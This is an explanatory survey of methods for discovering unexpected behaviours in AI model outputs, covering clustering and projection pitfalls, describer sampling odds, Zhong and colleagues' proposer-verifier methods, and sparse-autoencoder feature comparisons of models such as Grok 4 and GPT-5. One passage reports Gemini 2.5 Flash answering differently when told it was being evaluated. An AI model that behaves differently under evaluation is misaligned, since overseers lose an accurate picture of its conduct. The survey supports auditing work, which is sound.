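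HDBSCAN doesn't force unusual texts into a cluster, but its minimum cluster size can exclude a small group entirely. *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students* (2026) applied BERTopic to about 271,000 Reddit texts on AI in education, with a minimum cluster size of 541. The researchers requested between 10 and 15 topics, but five of the six runs produced the same six clusters, because BERTopic can merge HDBSCAN's clusters to reach a requested number but can't create more. A complaint that appeared in 500 texts could not have had its own cluster, however distinctive it was.

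Analysts can change the settings to leave fewer texts unassigned. Compton (2025), in *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models*, argues from 1,140 runs of BERTopic that this mainly adds sentences to the largest topics. The worry is plausible, since an odd reply is harder to find in a huge cluster than among the unassigned texts. But Compton's evidence is hard to interpret, because the relation between the number of unassigned sentences and the imbalance of the topics ran in opposite directions in the two collections, and the formula given for imbalance rises as the topics become more even.

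A large cluster can hide what the analyst is looking for. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) used BERTopic on posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. One dominant topic overshadowed more specific discussions, so the researchers ran the procedure again with different settings.

### What a projection can hide or invent

Analysts often compress embeddings to a few dimensions to draw a map or make clustering easier. Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the data vary most. If PCA reduces the four replies to one dimension, that dimension is almost exactly the topic axis. A and B land on the same spot, as do C and D, so no number of clusters can separate the compliments.

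A projection can also create groups. Four texts can all be equally far from one another in an embedding space, but a flat map has to place some of them closer together than others, and a reader may take those for a cluster. UMAP, the method BERTopic normally uses, is designed to keep each text near its closest neighbors and preserves larger distances less faithfully. A wide gap on a UMAP map therefore doesn't prove that two groups are very different, and texts that vary gradually can appear as separate groups.

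UMAP is also partly random, which affects any clusters found afterward. When Icard and colleagues used UMAP to measure how spread out their texts were, they ran it 30 times with different random seeds and averaged the distances. An analyst can't average clusters in the same way, but can repeat the run and see which ones reappear.

Compressing the embeddings before clustering sometimes helps and sometimes hurts. Icard's team used k-means to look for the four known kinds of text in their collection, and scored how well the clusters matched those kinds from 0 to 1. Reducing the embeddings to two dimensions with PCA raised the score from 0.67 to 0.85 for French texts embedded with Mistral's model, but lowered it from 0.61 to 0.47 for English texts embedded with XLM-RoBERTa. Someone searching for unknown behaviors can't compute this score, because it requires knowing the kinds in advance. If they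 notice a separate group of texts on a map, they can at least check whether those texts are also close together in the full embedding.

### Whether the describer sees a rare behavior

A describer usually reads only a sample of each cluster, so a behavior can go unnamed even if all its examples are in one place. Suppose 5 texts in a cluster of 100 mention goblins, and the describer reads 20 at random. The chance that it sees none of the five is

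(80/100) × (79/99) × (78/98) × (77/97) × (76/96) ≈ 0.32

The chance of at least one goblin among the 20 texts is therefore about 68%. The chance of exactly one, which would look like an accident, is about 42%, and the chance of two or more, which might suggest a pattern, is about 26%.

Now suppose the five texts are spread over five clusters of 100, and the describer reads 20 texts from each.

| | All five in one cluster | One in each of five clusters |
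|---|---|---|
| The describer sees at least one | 68% | 67% |
| It sees two or more in the same cluster | 26% | 0% |

The describer is about as likely to encounter a goblin as before, but it can never encounter two together. The description of a whole cluster would therefore mention goblins only if the describer included them on the basis of a single example.

Reading more texts helps when the examples share a cluster. Clio's describer gets 50 texts from each cluster. If the describer here read 50 of the 100, its chance of seeing two or more examples would rise to 82%. The share of texts with the behavior matters much more than the size of the cluster. Miller and Alexander (2025), in *Moving Past Single Metrics*, divided 30,000 Twitter biographies into as many as 20 clusters and had Google's Gemini name each one from 20 random biographies and the ten most frequent words. With 20 clusters,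 each held 1,500 biographies on average. If 5% of the biographies in a cluster that size shared a trait, Gemini would still have about a 26% chance of seeing two or more examples.

More clusters help only if the embedding places the examples close together. If the five goblin texts form their own small cluster, the describer reads all of them. But if the additional clusters just split cooking into baking and frying, the goblin texts may be scattered across even more clusters.

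Some findings are too rare to appear under either arrangement. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) studied errors by three AI scribes, products that write medical notes from consultations. The only kind of error that didn't fit earlier taxonomies was recording a treatment as given when the clinician had explicitly retracted it. The researchers based this category on a single consultation, in which two of the scribes made the error. A minimum cluster size of even ten would probably have excluded it.

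### How much the clusters change

Studies of stability often use the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which compares two ways of clustering the same texts. It counts the pairs of texts that share a cluster in both, then corrects for chance:

ARI = (shared pairs − pairs expected by chance) / (largest possible number − pairs expected by chance)

The largest possible number is taken as the average of the number of pairs each clustering puts together. An ARI of 1 means the clusterings are identical, and 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict. The four replies form six pairs. The split by topic puts two of these pairs together and the split by behavior puts two different ones together, so the splits share no pairs, while chance would predict 2 × 2 / 6, or about 0.67. The ARI is therefore (0 − 0.67) / (2 − 0.67), or −0.5. Both splits describe the replies correctly, so a low ARI doesn't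 show that either clustering is wrong.

Repeating a run with a different seed can change the clusters noticeably. *TriTopic* (2026) reports an ARI of about 0.72 between runs of standard tools, though it proposes a rival method, which a low figure would favor. *Clozing the Gap* (2026) ran k-means on GPT-2's word embeddings five times at each of several cluster counts. The ARI between runs fell as the number of clusters rose, though it stayed far above zero. These were embeddings of single words, but the decline is a reason to be cautious about systems that create thousands of clusters.

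Miller and Alexander found more stability. They repeated their clustering 100 times with different seeds, 100 times with a random 80% of the biographies, and 100 times with a random 80% of the embedding's dimensions, and the clusters remained similar. They measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, a related measure on which 1 is also perfect agreement. Agreement was generally 0.7 to 0.8 between one number of clusters and the next. Most new clusters came from splitting an old one, and all but 8 of about 200 drew at least half of their members from a single earlier cluster. The stability may be partly because they did not use UMAP. However, they tested only one dataset and one embedding model.

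The embedding model can matter more than the seed. When Icard and colleagues changed only the model, the clusters' match with the four known kinds of French text ranged from 0.39 to 0.85 after PCA. Rystrøm and colleagues compared embedding models by checking which of two statements each model placed closer to a third. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 is chance, agreement between pairs of models ranged from −0.4 to 0.9. General rankings only partly helped in choosing a model, since the one that agreed best with the experts ranked 14th on a standard benchmark for Danish.

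A broad conclusion may hold even when changing the number of clusters alters the details. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) used text to form groups with different employment patterns and tried seven settings from 2 to 10 groups. Text-based methods outperformed the alternatives at every setting, but the best text-based method varied between settings.

Like the agreement scores for TopicGPT, the ARI depends mainly on the large groups, so it reveals little about rare behavior. Suppose one run divides 1,000 replies into clusters of 495, 495 and 10, where the 10 are the only replies that mention goblins. A second run is identical except that it puts those 10 into one of the large clusters. The ARI between the runs is 0.98, even though the second run lacks the only cluster the developer cared about.

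### Whether any number of clusters is right

Texts have no natural units of difference that an analyst could use to set the number of clusters. Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond One Output*, interviewed 13 researchers who use language models for open-ended tasks and found no shared measure of diversity. The researchers judged it by reading outputs, and the number they needed to read varied from a handful to hundreds. One had noticed that a model's stories about a boy and his pet had many different plots, but the boy was always called Joe and the dog Fido. She asked whether such stories were similar. A writer who wants fresh plots needs to cluster the stories by plot, which would divide them into several groups, while a developer checking for repetitive names needs to cluster them by name, which would put them all in one.

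The number of groups also depends on what counts as the same thing. Some of the 618 verified findings in the study of AI scribes described the same error, so Fox and colleagues estimated the number of distinct errors. When a model grouped findings that a single correction would resolve, the result was about 265 errors. Grouping findings by the similarity of their descriptions gave between 352 and 529.

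Experts who agree on what is similar may still end up with different clusters. In Rystrøm's study, two experts agreed about 90% of the time on which of two statements was closer to a reference statement when each expert had placed one about three times as far from it as the other. But when software formed clusters from two experts' arrangements of the same 20 statements, the two sets of clusters had an ARI of only 0.33. If experts' clusters differ this much, a mismatch between a model's clusters and one expert's doesn't show that the model's clusters have the wrong granularity.

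Some choices are still worse than others for a given purpose. Reif and colleagues built GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as overlapping paths, and tested it against a plain list with crowd workers. The workers were 12 percentage points more accurate with the drawing when judging which of two sets was more varied, but with the list they were 6 points more accurate on questions about the details of one set and 10 points more accurate at telling two sets apart. A coarse clustering is similarly useful for an overview, but someone looking for an unusual behavior needs small groups and access to the texts. The researchers in the interviews regarded outliers as especially important for reliability and safety, and a coarse clustering is most likely to hide those outputs inside a larger group.

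Miller and Alexander recommend examining several numbers of clusters instead of searching for the best one. In their data, a group whose names included "MAGA" and "Patriot" persisted from 6 clusters to 11, while one called "Soulful Truths Matter" broke up. A group that persists is less likely to be an accident of one setting, but it may reflect a prominent topic. A group that appears at only one setting could be noise, or it could be a rare behavior that was merged into a larger group when there were fewer clusters. An analyst can find out which by looking for the same behavior in new replies.

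## Describing in words how two collections of text differ

An analyst with two collections of texts can skip the clustering and ask a language model how the collections differ. A model that reads only a few texts from each will notice many differences that are due to chance, and reading everything may be slow or impossible. Ruiqi Zhong, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, led three papers on this problem between 2022 and 2024. In their basic method, one model reads a few texts and suggests differences, then another model checks each suggestion on many texts.

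### Suggesting from ten texts, checking on hundreds

*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) calls the two models the proposer and the verifier. The proposer was GPT-3, which could handle only 2,048 tokens at a time, so each prompt contained five texts from each collection. The prompt ended with the start of a sentence for GPT-3 to finish, "Compared to group 0, each sentence from group 1".

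Five random texts may not include any that show the difference. The researchers therefore trained a classifier to guess which collection a text came from. They drew ten sets of examples from the 5% of texts it classified most confidently, ten from the top 20% and ten from all the texts. GPT-3 finished the sentence twice for each set, which gave 3 × 10 × 2 = 60 candidate hypotheses.

Without constraints, GPT-3 would write something like "is more positive, while sentences from group 0 are ungrammatical". This makes two claims, and the second is about a whole group, while the verifier can only examine individual texts. The program therefore blocked words such as "group" and cut the sentence off at the first comma or period.

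The verifier was UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions. For each candidate, it received 400 random pairs of texts, one from each collection, with a question such as "Is it true that sentence A is more positive?" The program returned the five candidates with the best scores.

Some arithmetic shows why a few texts are enough for suggesting but not for checking. Suppose 30% of a newer assistant's replies open with a compliment, against 10% of the older one's. A proposer might notice this if at least two of the five newer replies have a compliment and none of the older ones do. Now suppose the true rate is 20% for both versions, so there is nothing to find. With randomly drawn replies, the same pattern turns up this often:

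| | Rates of 30% and 10% | Rates of 20% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| In a single prompt | 28% | 9% |
| In at least one of 30 prompts | over 99.9% | 93% |

Thirty small prompts will almost certainly produce the real difference, but they will probably produce a false one too. The proposer only has to generate the right hypothesis once, because the verifier can discard the others.

### Scoring a hypothesis

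Let h(x₁, x₀) be 1 if people would say that text x₁ has more of the stated property than text x₀, and 0 otherwise. The classification accuracy of the hypothesis is

CA(h) = E[h(x₁, x₀)]

where E is the average over random pairs, with x₁ from the collection that should have more of the property and x₀ from the other. It is the share of pairs in which someone who knew only the hypothesis could tell which text came from which collection.

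Asking people about every pair would be expensive, so the verifier's answer V (1 for yes, 0 for no) stands in for theirs. A model may say yes too readily or lean toward whichever text comes first. The program therefore asks twice, with the texts in both orders, and computes

ĥ = ½ × (V(x₁, x₀) − V(x₀, x₁) + 1)

A verifier that says yes both times, or no both times, gives a score of ½, as if it had guessed. Pairs in which the texts really are equal also score ½. For the assistant's compliments, with a verifier that makes no mistakes, the calculation looks like this:

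| Newer reply | Older reply | Share of pairs | Score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliment | No compliment | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 1 | 0.27 |
| Compliment | Compliment | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | ½ | 0.015 |
| No compliment | No compliment | 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 | ½ | 0.315 |
| No compliment | Compliment | 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.60, only 0.10 above the score for guessing, even though the habit has tripled. In general, a property true of a share p of one collection and q of the other scores ½ + (p − q)/2, so the score depends only on the difference between the two rates. With 400 pairs, the standard error (the typical size of an error due to chance) is about 0.014 in this example, small enough to distinguish 0.60 from 0.5. With five pairs, it would be about 0.12.

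The formula gives rare behaviors low scores. If 1% of the newer replies mention goblins and none of the older ones do, the hypothesis describing that difference scores 0.505. The proposer might well suggest it, since the classifier could learn to recognize the word and place those replies among its most confident 5%. But five differences that occur more often would push it off the final list. A developer looking for oddities should read all 60 candidates, not just the top five.

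### The 2022 benchmark

GPT-3 was not very good at this task without further training. Zhong and colleagues compiled 302 hypotheses, such as "loves school" and "is written in first person", had GPT-3 write texts to fit them, and paid people to check the fit. They then trained the proposer and the verifier on these examples.

For the test, they took 54 tasks in which a classifier has to sort texts into two classes and for which people had already described one class in words. They compared the system's five descriptions with the human ones, without knowing which version of the system had produced them, and counted the best of the five. These are the numbers of tasks:

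| System | Same as the human description, or close | Correlated, but a different meaning | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller GPT-3, no training, no verifier | 4 (7%) | 6 | 44 |
| The same with a verifier | 17 (31%) | 10 | 27 |
| The same with a verifier and training | 33 (61%) | 10 | 11 |
| Larger GPT-3 with both | 41 (76%) | 7 | 6 |
| Control limited to the training hypotheses | 10 (19%) | 21 | 23 |

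Adding the verifier to the untrained model more than quadrupled its success, so GPT-3 had often generated a good description but had no way to identify it. A person still has to choose among the five descriptions. The best system's top-ranked description was the same as the human one, or close to it, in 32 tasks (59%).

The control used a proposer that could suggest only the 302 hypotheses from training. It did much worse, so the trained proposer was probably not just repeating them. But the control still produced 21 descriptions that were only correlated with the real difference. A verifier choosing from a fixed list will often find something that goes along with the real difference, much as "is about earthquake" goes along with messages from people who need shelter.

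These percentages are out of date, because current models are far more capable and can read many more texts at once. Grading the descriptions has also become easier. The automatic similarity score available in 2022 gave the best system 0.930 and the worst 0.899, too close to be informative, so the researchers rated 1,350 descriptions by hand. *Understanding Autonomous Driving Datasets by Describing Differences between Image Subsets* (2026), which applies the idea to images, uses a language model to grade the descriptions. The model gave the same score as a person for 80.3% of more than 1,000 hypotheses.

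The system's most interesting results were about the datasets themselves. Several research groups had used one called SUBJ to test whether models can tell subjective from objective writing. The system's description of the "objective" texts was "is a plot summary of a film", and its description of the "subjective" ones was "is a quote from a film review". Zhong and colleagues checked the paper that introduced SUBJ and found that its makers had collected the texts from these two sources. The human descriptions mentioned only objectivity and subjectivity, so the benchmark counted descriptions like the system's as unrelated. Scoring by agreement with people therefore penalizes accurate descriptions that people missed.

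In a dataset of text messages, the system described spam as having "a higher number of hyperlinks". To test whether this affected a classifier trained on the dataset, the researchers gave it ten of their own harmless messages with links. It labeled all ten as spam, but none of them after the researchers removed the links. In a third dataset, about whether one sentence contradicts another, the system found that the contradictions contained more negative statements. Other researchers had already published that flaw in 2018.

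### Adding a goal

Two large collections can differ in hundreds of ways, and many true differences are useless. If one collection contains essays with high grades and the other contains those with low grades, "achieves higher scores" is true by definition. *Goal Driven Discovery of Distributional Differences via Language Descriptions* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore introduces a method, D5, in which the user states a goal, such as finding which writing styles earn high grades. The proposer is given the goal and up to 25 texts from each collection, and the verifier now judges one text at a time.

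The validity of a hypothesis is the difference between two averages:

V(h) = average of T(h, x) over collection A − average of T(h, x) over collection B

Here T(h, x) is how certain people are that the property holds of text x, from 0 to 1, averaged over three crowd workers. If they were always fully certain and correct, the compliments would have a validity of 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20, and CA would be ½ + V/2. The researchers compute V on a half of the data that the proposer never saw. They also rate each hypothesis from 0 to 2 on whether it would be worth knowing if it were true:

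| Criterion | What raters consider | Example rated 0 | Example rated 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Does it bear on the goal? | "argue for abortion", when the goal is to study style | "write in first person" |
| Novelty | Could someone think of it in five minutes without seeing the texts? | "contain more negative language", for bad airline reviews | "mention a language barrier with the crew members" |
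| Significance | How useful would it be to learn this? | "accuses the team pushing out a bad product" | "says the wrench is missing" |

Novelty is the criterion closest to what a developer means by "unexpected", and it was the one on which the three researchers who rated the descriptions agreed least. Their agreement was 0.37 for novelty and 0.56 for relevance, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

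They compared the hypotheses GPT-3 proposed with and without a goal for 100 real problems. With a goal, 79% were directly relevant, compared with 52% without one. Average novelty also rose, from 0.97 to 1.24, perhaps because GPT-3 listed the most obvious differences when it had no goal.

A second test used synthetic collections that differed in two ways. For example, one might be in English and mostly about sports, and the other in French and mostly about art, with a goal that concerned only the topic. With GPT-4 as the proposer, the system's top answer matched the intended one in 27% of cases with a goal and 15% without. Without the verifier, the figures were 8% and 5%. The best setup reached 53% when related answers also counted. Part of the goal's advantage comes from the test's design, because without a goal the system has no way to know that a true difference such as "is in English"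 is not the intended answer.

Like LLooM's seeds, a goal in D5 can exclude surprises unrelated to it. If the goal were to learn how two assistants treat their users, raters would mark "offers a table" as irrelevant. D5 would also make verbal tics harder to find. To avoid hypotheses about single words, it selects texts so that no word is much more common on one side of the prompt, which could hide a model's frequent mentions of goblins from the proposer.

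### What D5 found

Zhong and colleagues collected 675 problems from business, politics, the humanities, health and machine learning, with a total of 4.4 million texts. D5 produced 3,296 findings. Checking them with crowd workers was expensive, so the researchers hand-picked 21 that were relevant, easy to judge and likely to pass. Of these, 13 were still statistically significant after a correction for testing several at once. Because of how the 21 were selected, we can infer little from this result about how many of the other findings are true.

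Some of the 13 are unsurprising. Headlines from 2020 discussed the coronavirus more than those from 2019, and passengers on Air Canada's low-cost subsidiary complained more about legroom. A less obvious finding concerned language models deciding whether a statement supports or undermines a claim. The researchers looked at undermining statements that only one of two models judged correctly. Those that a version of GPT-3 got wrong used positive or uplifting language more often. The model may have interpreted "undermining" as a negative tone instead of a logical relation.

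Compared with the crowd workers, the verifier overestimated the difference for all 13 findings, usually by more than a factor of two. For legroom, it estimated 0.38 and the workers 0.16. One likely reason is that the verifier scored the hypotheses on the same half of the data they came from, which favors hypotheses that happened to fit that half. The two sets of scores still ranked the findings similarly, with a correlation of 0.71, so the verifier was more useful for choosing which hypotheses to test than for measuring how large a difference is.

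Crowd workers make mistakes too. Someone who reads "Really love the flight!!" may accept that the review praises the breakfast, although it doesn't mention breakfast. The instructions warned against this. The wording of a hypothesis can also determine the result in advance. When comparing reviews of two airlines, the proposer wrote "mentions American Airlines' staff being unfriendly and unhelpful", which could hardly be true of a review of Delta. A hypothesis comparing two assistants would have the same fault if it named one of them.

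Checking a property text by text is still common. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) has a judge decide whether each document has the property, and the judge is told to answer no when unsure. It accepts a difference if the rates in the two collections are more than one percentage point apart. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) places D5 in a growing literature on "hypothesis generation" in economics and computer science.

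### Fitting several descriptions at once

D5 scores each hypothesis separately, so its list can contain the same finding several times. For one set of airline reviews, it returned two differently worded hypotheses about complaints of rude staff. *Explaining Datasets in Words* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead looks for a set of descriptions that work well together.

Suppose "opens with a compliment" and "flatters the user" are true of exactly the same replies and both score 0.60, while "offers a table" scores 0.575. Ranking by score puts the two equivalent descriptions first. If a statistical model already uses one of them to predict which assistant wrote a reply, adding the other doesn't improve its predictions, but adding "offers a table" still can.

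In the 2024 paper, each description φ becomes a feature that is 1 if a language model judges it true of a text and 0 if not. Each feature has a weight w, and the probability of a text is proportional to

exp(w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + …)

If "is in English" has a weight of −5 and "is sports-related" has a weight of 3, a sports text in another language gets a value of exp(3), or about 20, while an English text about something else gets exp(−5), or about 0.007. The same building block works for clustering, tracking how a collection changes over time, and comparing labeled groups.

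The weights are easy to adjust in small steps, but sentences are not, since there is nothing halfway between "offers a table" and "opens with a compliment". The method gets around this as follows:

1. It replaces each description with a direction in the embedding space and adjusts the directions and weights until the model fits the data well.
2. It sorts sample texts by how closely they match a direction, and a language model suggests what the texts at the high end have in common.
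3. It keeps the five suggestions that best track the direction, and chooses the one that fits the data best.
4. It removes the least useful description in the set, finds a new direction for that place, and repeats the process.

On five collections with known topics, this method scored 0.64 out of 1 for recovering the topics. Asking a language model for topics directly scored 0.27, and GoalEx, which was built for this task, scored 0.62. K-means scored 0.65 but doesn't produce descriptions. The method's score fell from 0.64 to 0.50 when the researchers used an embedding with no information about which texts are similar, so it depends heavily on the embedding. It may therefore have trouble with habits that an embedding represents only weakly, such as a flattering tone, although the language model can still choose its own words to describe any direction it is given.

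Zhong and colleagues also used the method to sort users' requests in WildChat and to find the kinds of questions on which people preferred one language model to another. The method was slow, taking roughly 100,000 calls to a language model to test about 100 descriptions on 1,024 conversations. Some descriptions still overlapped, and the researchers suggest a heavier penalty for overlap or a separate step to remove duplicates.

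### Differences that stay entangled or unnamed

If two properties always occur together, more comparisons can't separate them. In SUBJ, the texts from film reviews were also the subjective ones, so "is subjective" and "is from a film review" would get nearly the same score on any sample. Fitting the descriptions together doesn't help, because the model would keep one and drop the other more or less arbitrarily. The analyst needs texts that have one property without the other, such as subjective writing that isn't about films. Removing the links from the ten messages worked because it produced such texts, with everything else about them unchanged.

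When two properties overlap only partly, testing another hypothesis can help distinguish them. D5 found that women mentioned children or family more often than men did when describing happy moments. But women might also mention people of any kind more often, so the difference might not be specific to families. Zhong and colleagues suggest having a language model propose such alternatives for the analyst to test.

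Some differences between collections aren't visible in any single text. For example, a new version of an assistant might give less varied answers, even though each answer looks normal. A verifier that is given one or two texts at a time can't check whether variety has dropped. It could confirm that the new version's stories about a boy and his pet call the boy Joe more often, but only if the proposer had suggested that difference.

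The verifier also can't find a property that no hypothesis mentions. If none of the 60 hypotheses is about compliments, the method won't report a difference in compliments, and low scores for all 60 don't prove that the collections are alike. The classifier that selects the example texts could partly warn of this. If it can tell which of two new replies came from the newer version 90% of the time, while the best hypothesis manages 60%, then either the collections differ in many small ways or the proposer has missed something.

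More prompts and a stronger proposer make a miss less likely, but the candidates are still limited to what a language model proposes after reading a few texts. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, instead train a sparse autoencoder on the texts' embeddings, select the features that best predict the outcome of interest, and only then have a language model describe those features. They report that on real datasets their method produced about twice as many statistically significant findings as the methods they compared it with, and that it needs a tenth to a hundredth of the computation of recent methods based on language models.

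## Using sparse autoencoder features as ready-made categories

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can supply thousands of candidate categories without a language model having to name them first. An analyst counts how often each one occurs in two sets of replies, then has a language model describe only those whose counts differ. This avoids having a model guess differences from a handful of texts, but the search can find only what the SAE has learned to represent.

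### How a sparse autoencoder forms categories

While a language model reads a text, it represents each token as a list of numbers, called activations. A single number in the list is hard to interpret because it usually responds to many unrelated things. An SAE is a small network that rewrites the list as a combination of features, only a few of which are active for any one token. From the activations x, it computes the strength of each feature, z, and then uses these strengths to reconstruct the activations as x̂:

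z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

Training adjusts the numbers in W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂, and ReLU turns negative values into 0. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper that recommends SAEs for discovering unknown concepts, give a common loss function for this training:

loss = ‖x̂ − x‖² + λ × Σ |zᵢ|

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second grows with the total strength of the active features, and λ sets its weight.

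Suppose the activations are two numbers, (3, 4), and the SAE has three features with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE can reconstruct the activations perfectly as 3 times the first direction plus 4 times the second, or as 5 times the third direction alone. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0.7 for the combination and 0.5 for the single feature, so training favors the single feature. Many recent SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest features, setting the rest to 0.

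An SAE can have many more features than the activations have dimensions. The reasoning is that a large collection of text contains many concepts, but a single sentence contains only a few. The SAE learns its features without anyone specifying them in advance. Afterward, a language model names each feature by comparing texts that activate it with texts that don't.

### Labeling replies with a reader model

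Most researchers use SAEs to study the model that produced the activations. For example, *Fantastic Reasoning Behaviors and Where to Find Them* (2025) treats each feature's direction as a reasoning behavior. In *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues study texts instead. They run replies from any other model through one fixed "reader" model and use its SAE features to label them. Their forum post on the same project, *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, compares the features to tags.

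Their reader is Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The company Goodfire had trained an SAE with 65,536 features on its activations, using a public collection of a million chats. A comparison of two sets of replies goes as follows:

1. The reader processes each reply, and the SAE gives the strength of every feature at every token.
2. For each feature, the program keeps the highest strength in the reply. An average would dilute a compliment that takes up three words of a long answer.
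3. The program counts the share of replies in each set in which a feature is active at all, and subtracts one share from the other.
4. It takes up to 200 features with the largest differences, ignoring any below 3 percentage points. A language model writes new labels for them from ten replies with the feature and ten without it.
5. A language model condenses the labels into at most ten hypotheses.
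6. A judge checks each hypothesis against every reply.

The third step counts a reply with one goblin the same as a reply with ten. The threshold in the fourth step excludes rare habits. If goblins appeared in 1% of the newer version's replies and none of the older version's, even a perfect goblin feature would show a difference of only 1 percentage point, below the threshold of 3.

Jiang and colleagues first tested whether the features could recover differences they already knew. They compared descriptions of films in one genre with descriptions of other films, and ordinary chatbot replies with the same replies rewritten in 13 tones. GPT-5 graded how well the top five features matched the known difference, giving 1 for the same meaning, 0.5 for a related one and 0 for no relation. As a baseline, they gave GPT-5 both sets of texts and asked it to describe the main difference in one sentence.

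| | SAE features | GPT-5 asked directly |
|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Tones | 0.80 | 0.78 |

The features picked up such differences, but asking a strong model worked about as well for tones and better for genres. Some features had labels that an analyst would struggle to use. The top feature for the "casual" tone was labeled "Casual/cool slang and informal speech patterns", while the top one for "organized" was about transitions between questions and answers in educational content.

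### Grok 4 and nine other models

The researchers then looked for unknown differences. They gave 1,000 chat prompts to Grok 4, a model from xAI, and to nine other leading models of 2025. A feature counted as distinctive of Grok 4 only if it was more common in Grok 4's replies than in those of every other model. After the judge checked the features, the largest difference was in offers of further help, which Grok 4 made 46 percentage points more often than GPT-5, the closest other model. Grok 4 was also about 46 points more likely to ask for more context, and about 20 points more likely to add a disclaimer about the reliability or subjectivity of its answer. One prompt was a riddle about eggs in a carton, but its final question was how many had left the basket. Grok 4 pointed out that there was no earlier mention of a basket, and answered the riddle under several interpretations.

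Jiang and colleagues built two baselines in which a language model lists the differences between replies to each prompt, then either summarizes or clusters them. The clustering baseline also found Grok 4's offers of further help, with almost the same difference (46 points). It didn't find that GPT-OSS-120B produced malformed special characters in more of its replies than any other model (35 points). A language model that compares replies by meaning might easily miss a garbled symbol, while an SAE can have a feature for it.

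The baselines used more tokens, mainly because they had to reprocess the replies for each comparison, while the features of a reply can be reused.

| Comparison | SAE | Summarizing baseline | Clustering baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model against nine others | 3.5 million | 25.3 million | 27.5 million |
| One model against another | 0.7 million | 1.7 million | 1.3 million |

The claim that the SAE method is two to eight times cheaper comes from these token totals. They combine tokens from models with different prices, so they are only a rough guide to cost. The SAE's hypotheses also held up more often than the baselines' when many models were involved. With only two models, the success rates were similar, and the SAE's hypotheses applied to a similar or slightly smaller share of the replies. Kempf and colleagues later found a simple language-model method competitive with SAEs in a direct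 comparison.

Another experiment shows how the choice of comparison can mislead. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 2,000 programming problems with and without a note that it was being evaluated. With the note, it was 22 points more likely to give a structured, step-by-step analysis. A note that it was deployed in production had a similar effect, at 18 points, so most of the change may have come from adding any such note, rather than from the model trying harder under observation.

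### Features that occur together

Features can also reveal habits that depend on the prompt. Jiang and colleagues measure how strongly two features i and j go together by their normalized pointwise mutual information:

NPMI = log[P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j))] / −log P(i, j)

P(i) is the share of texts with feature i, and P(i, j) is the share with both features. The score is 0 if the features occur together only as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they always occur together. If each feature occurs in 2% of texts and both occur in 1%, the score is 0.70. Most high-scoring pairs, such as "dog" and "pet", are uninteresting, so the program keeps only pairs whose labels have dissimilar embeddings.

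To test this, the researchers planted unusual combinations in a large collection of ordinary text. The SAE method recovered them even when they made up a small fraction of the collection. For the baseline, a language model read 10,000 texts in ten batches and listed up to ten correlations in each. The table shows the number of batches in which it found each planted combination:

| Planted combination | 0.2% of texts | 0.5% of texts | 1% of texts |
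|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian with emojis | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Baseball rules in slang | 0 | 4 | 10 |
| Economics in an academic tone | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Economics with a conservative slant | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The test somewhat favors the SAE. The researchers searched its list of pairs for keywords such as "Croatian" and "emoji", while an analyst who didn't know what had been planted would have to notice the right pairs among many others. The language model could list only ten correlations per batch, and real correlations may have filled the list in place of the planted ones.

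The method also found a correlation that nobody had planted and that the language-model baseline missed. In 10,000 examples from the training data of Tulu 3, an open model, prompts with math, lists and mathematical notation were correlated with a "hope" feature in the replies. The researchers read the examples and found that many answers to math problems contained the phrase "I hope it is correct". They then tested Tulu 3 on new prompts and found that it had learned the phrase, which it tended to use when a problem had several parts and a character in it, sometimes even when the problem was about programming. The phrase had come from a formatting instruction given to the model that generated the training data.

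This is a convincing example of an unexpected behavior because few people would think to test whether a named character in a problem makes a model express hope. The SAE provided only the first clue, and people then identified the phrase and designed the prompts that showed what triggered it.

Jiang and colleagues also compared five OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5. They looked for features that became more common with each successive model, relabeled the top 50, and had a judge check the resulting hypotheses. Successive models gave more nuanced explanations that acknowledged trade-offs, and from GPT-4.1 onward they offered personalized follow-ups. This method would have missed a habit that appeared in one model and disappeared from the next.

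To find behaviors that depend on the prompt, they looked for pairs of prompt and reply features whose association grew stronger over time. This left about 70 pairs, from which they picked one largely because it interested them. Its reply feature was labeled "poetic descriptions of dynamic natural phenomena", but a new label based on these replies suggested that models were describing objects as if they were alive. On 185 new role-play prompts, the judge found that later models did this more often, and GPT-5 did it almost every time.

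### Clustering along a chosen axis

Because each feature has a label, an analyst can remove the features for topic before clustering. Jiang and colleagues measure the similarity of two texts by the number of features they share, divided by the number active in either. Suppose three replies have these features:

| Reply | Active features |
|---|---|
| A | cooking, eggs |
| B | cooking, eggs, compliment |
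| C | travel, Lisbon, compliment |

A and B share two of three features, for a similarity of 0.67, while B and C share one of five, for a similarity of 0.2. If the analyst keeps only features about how the assistant treats the user, B and C become identical, and A no longer resembles either of them. The analyst can't filter an ordinary embedding this way because its individual numbers don't have specific meanings.

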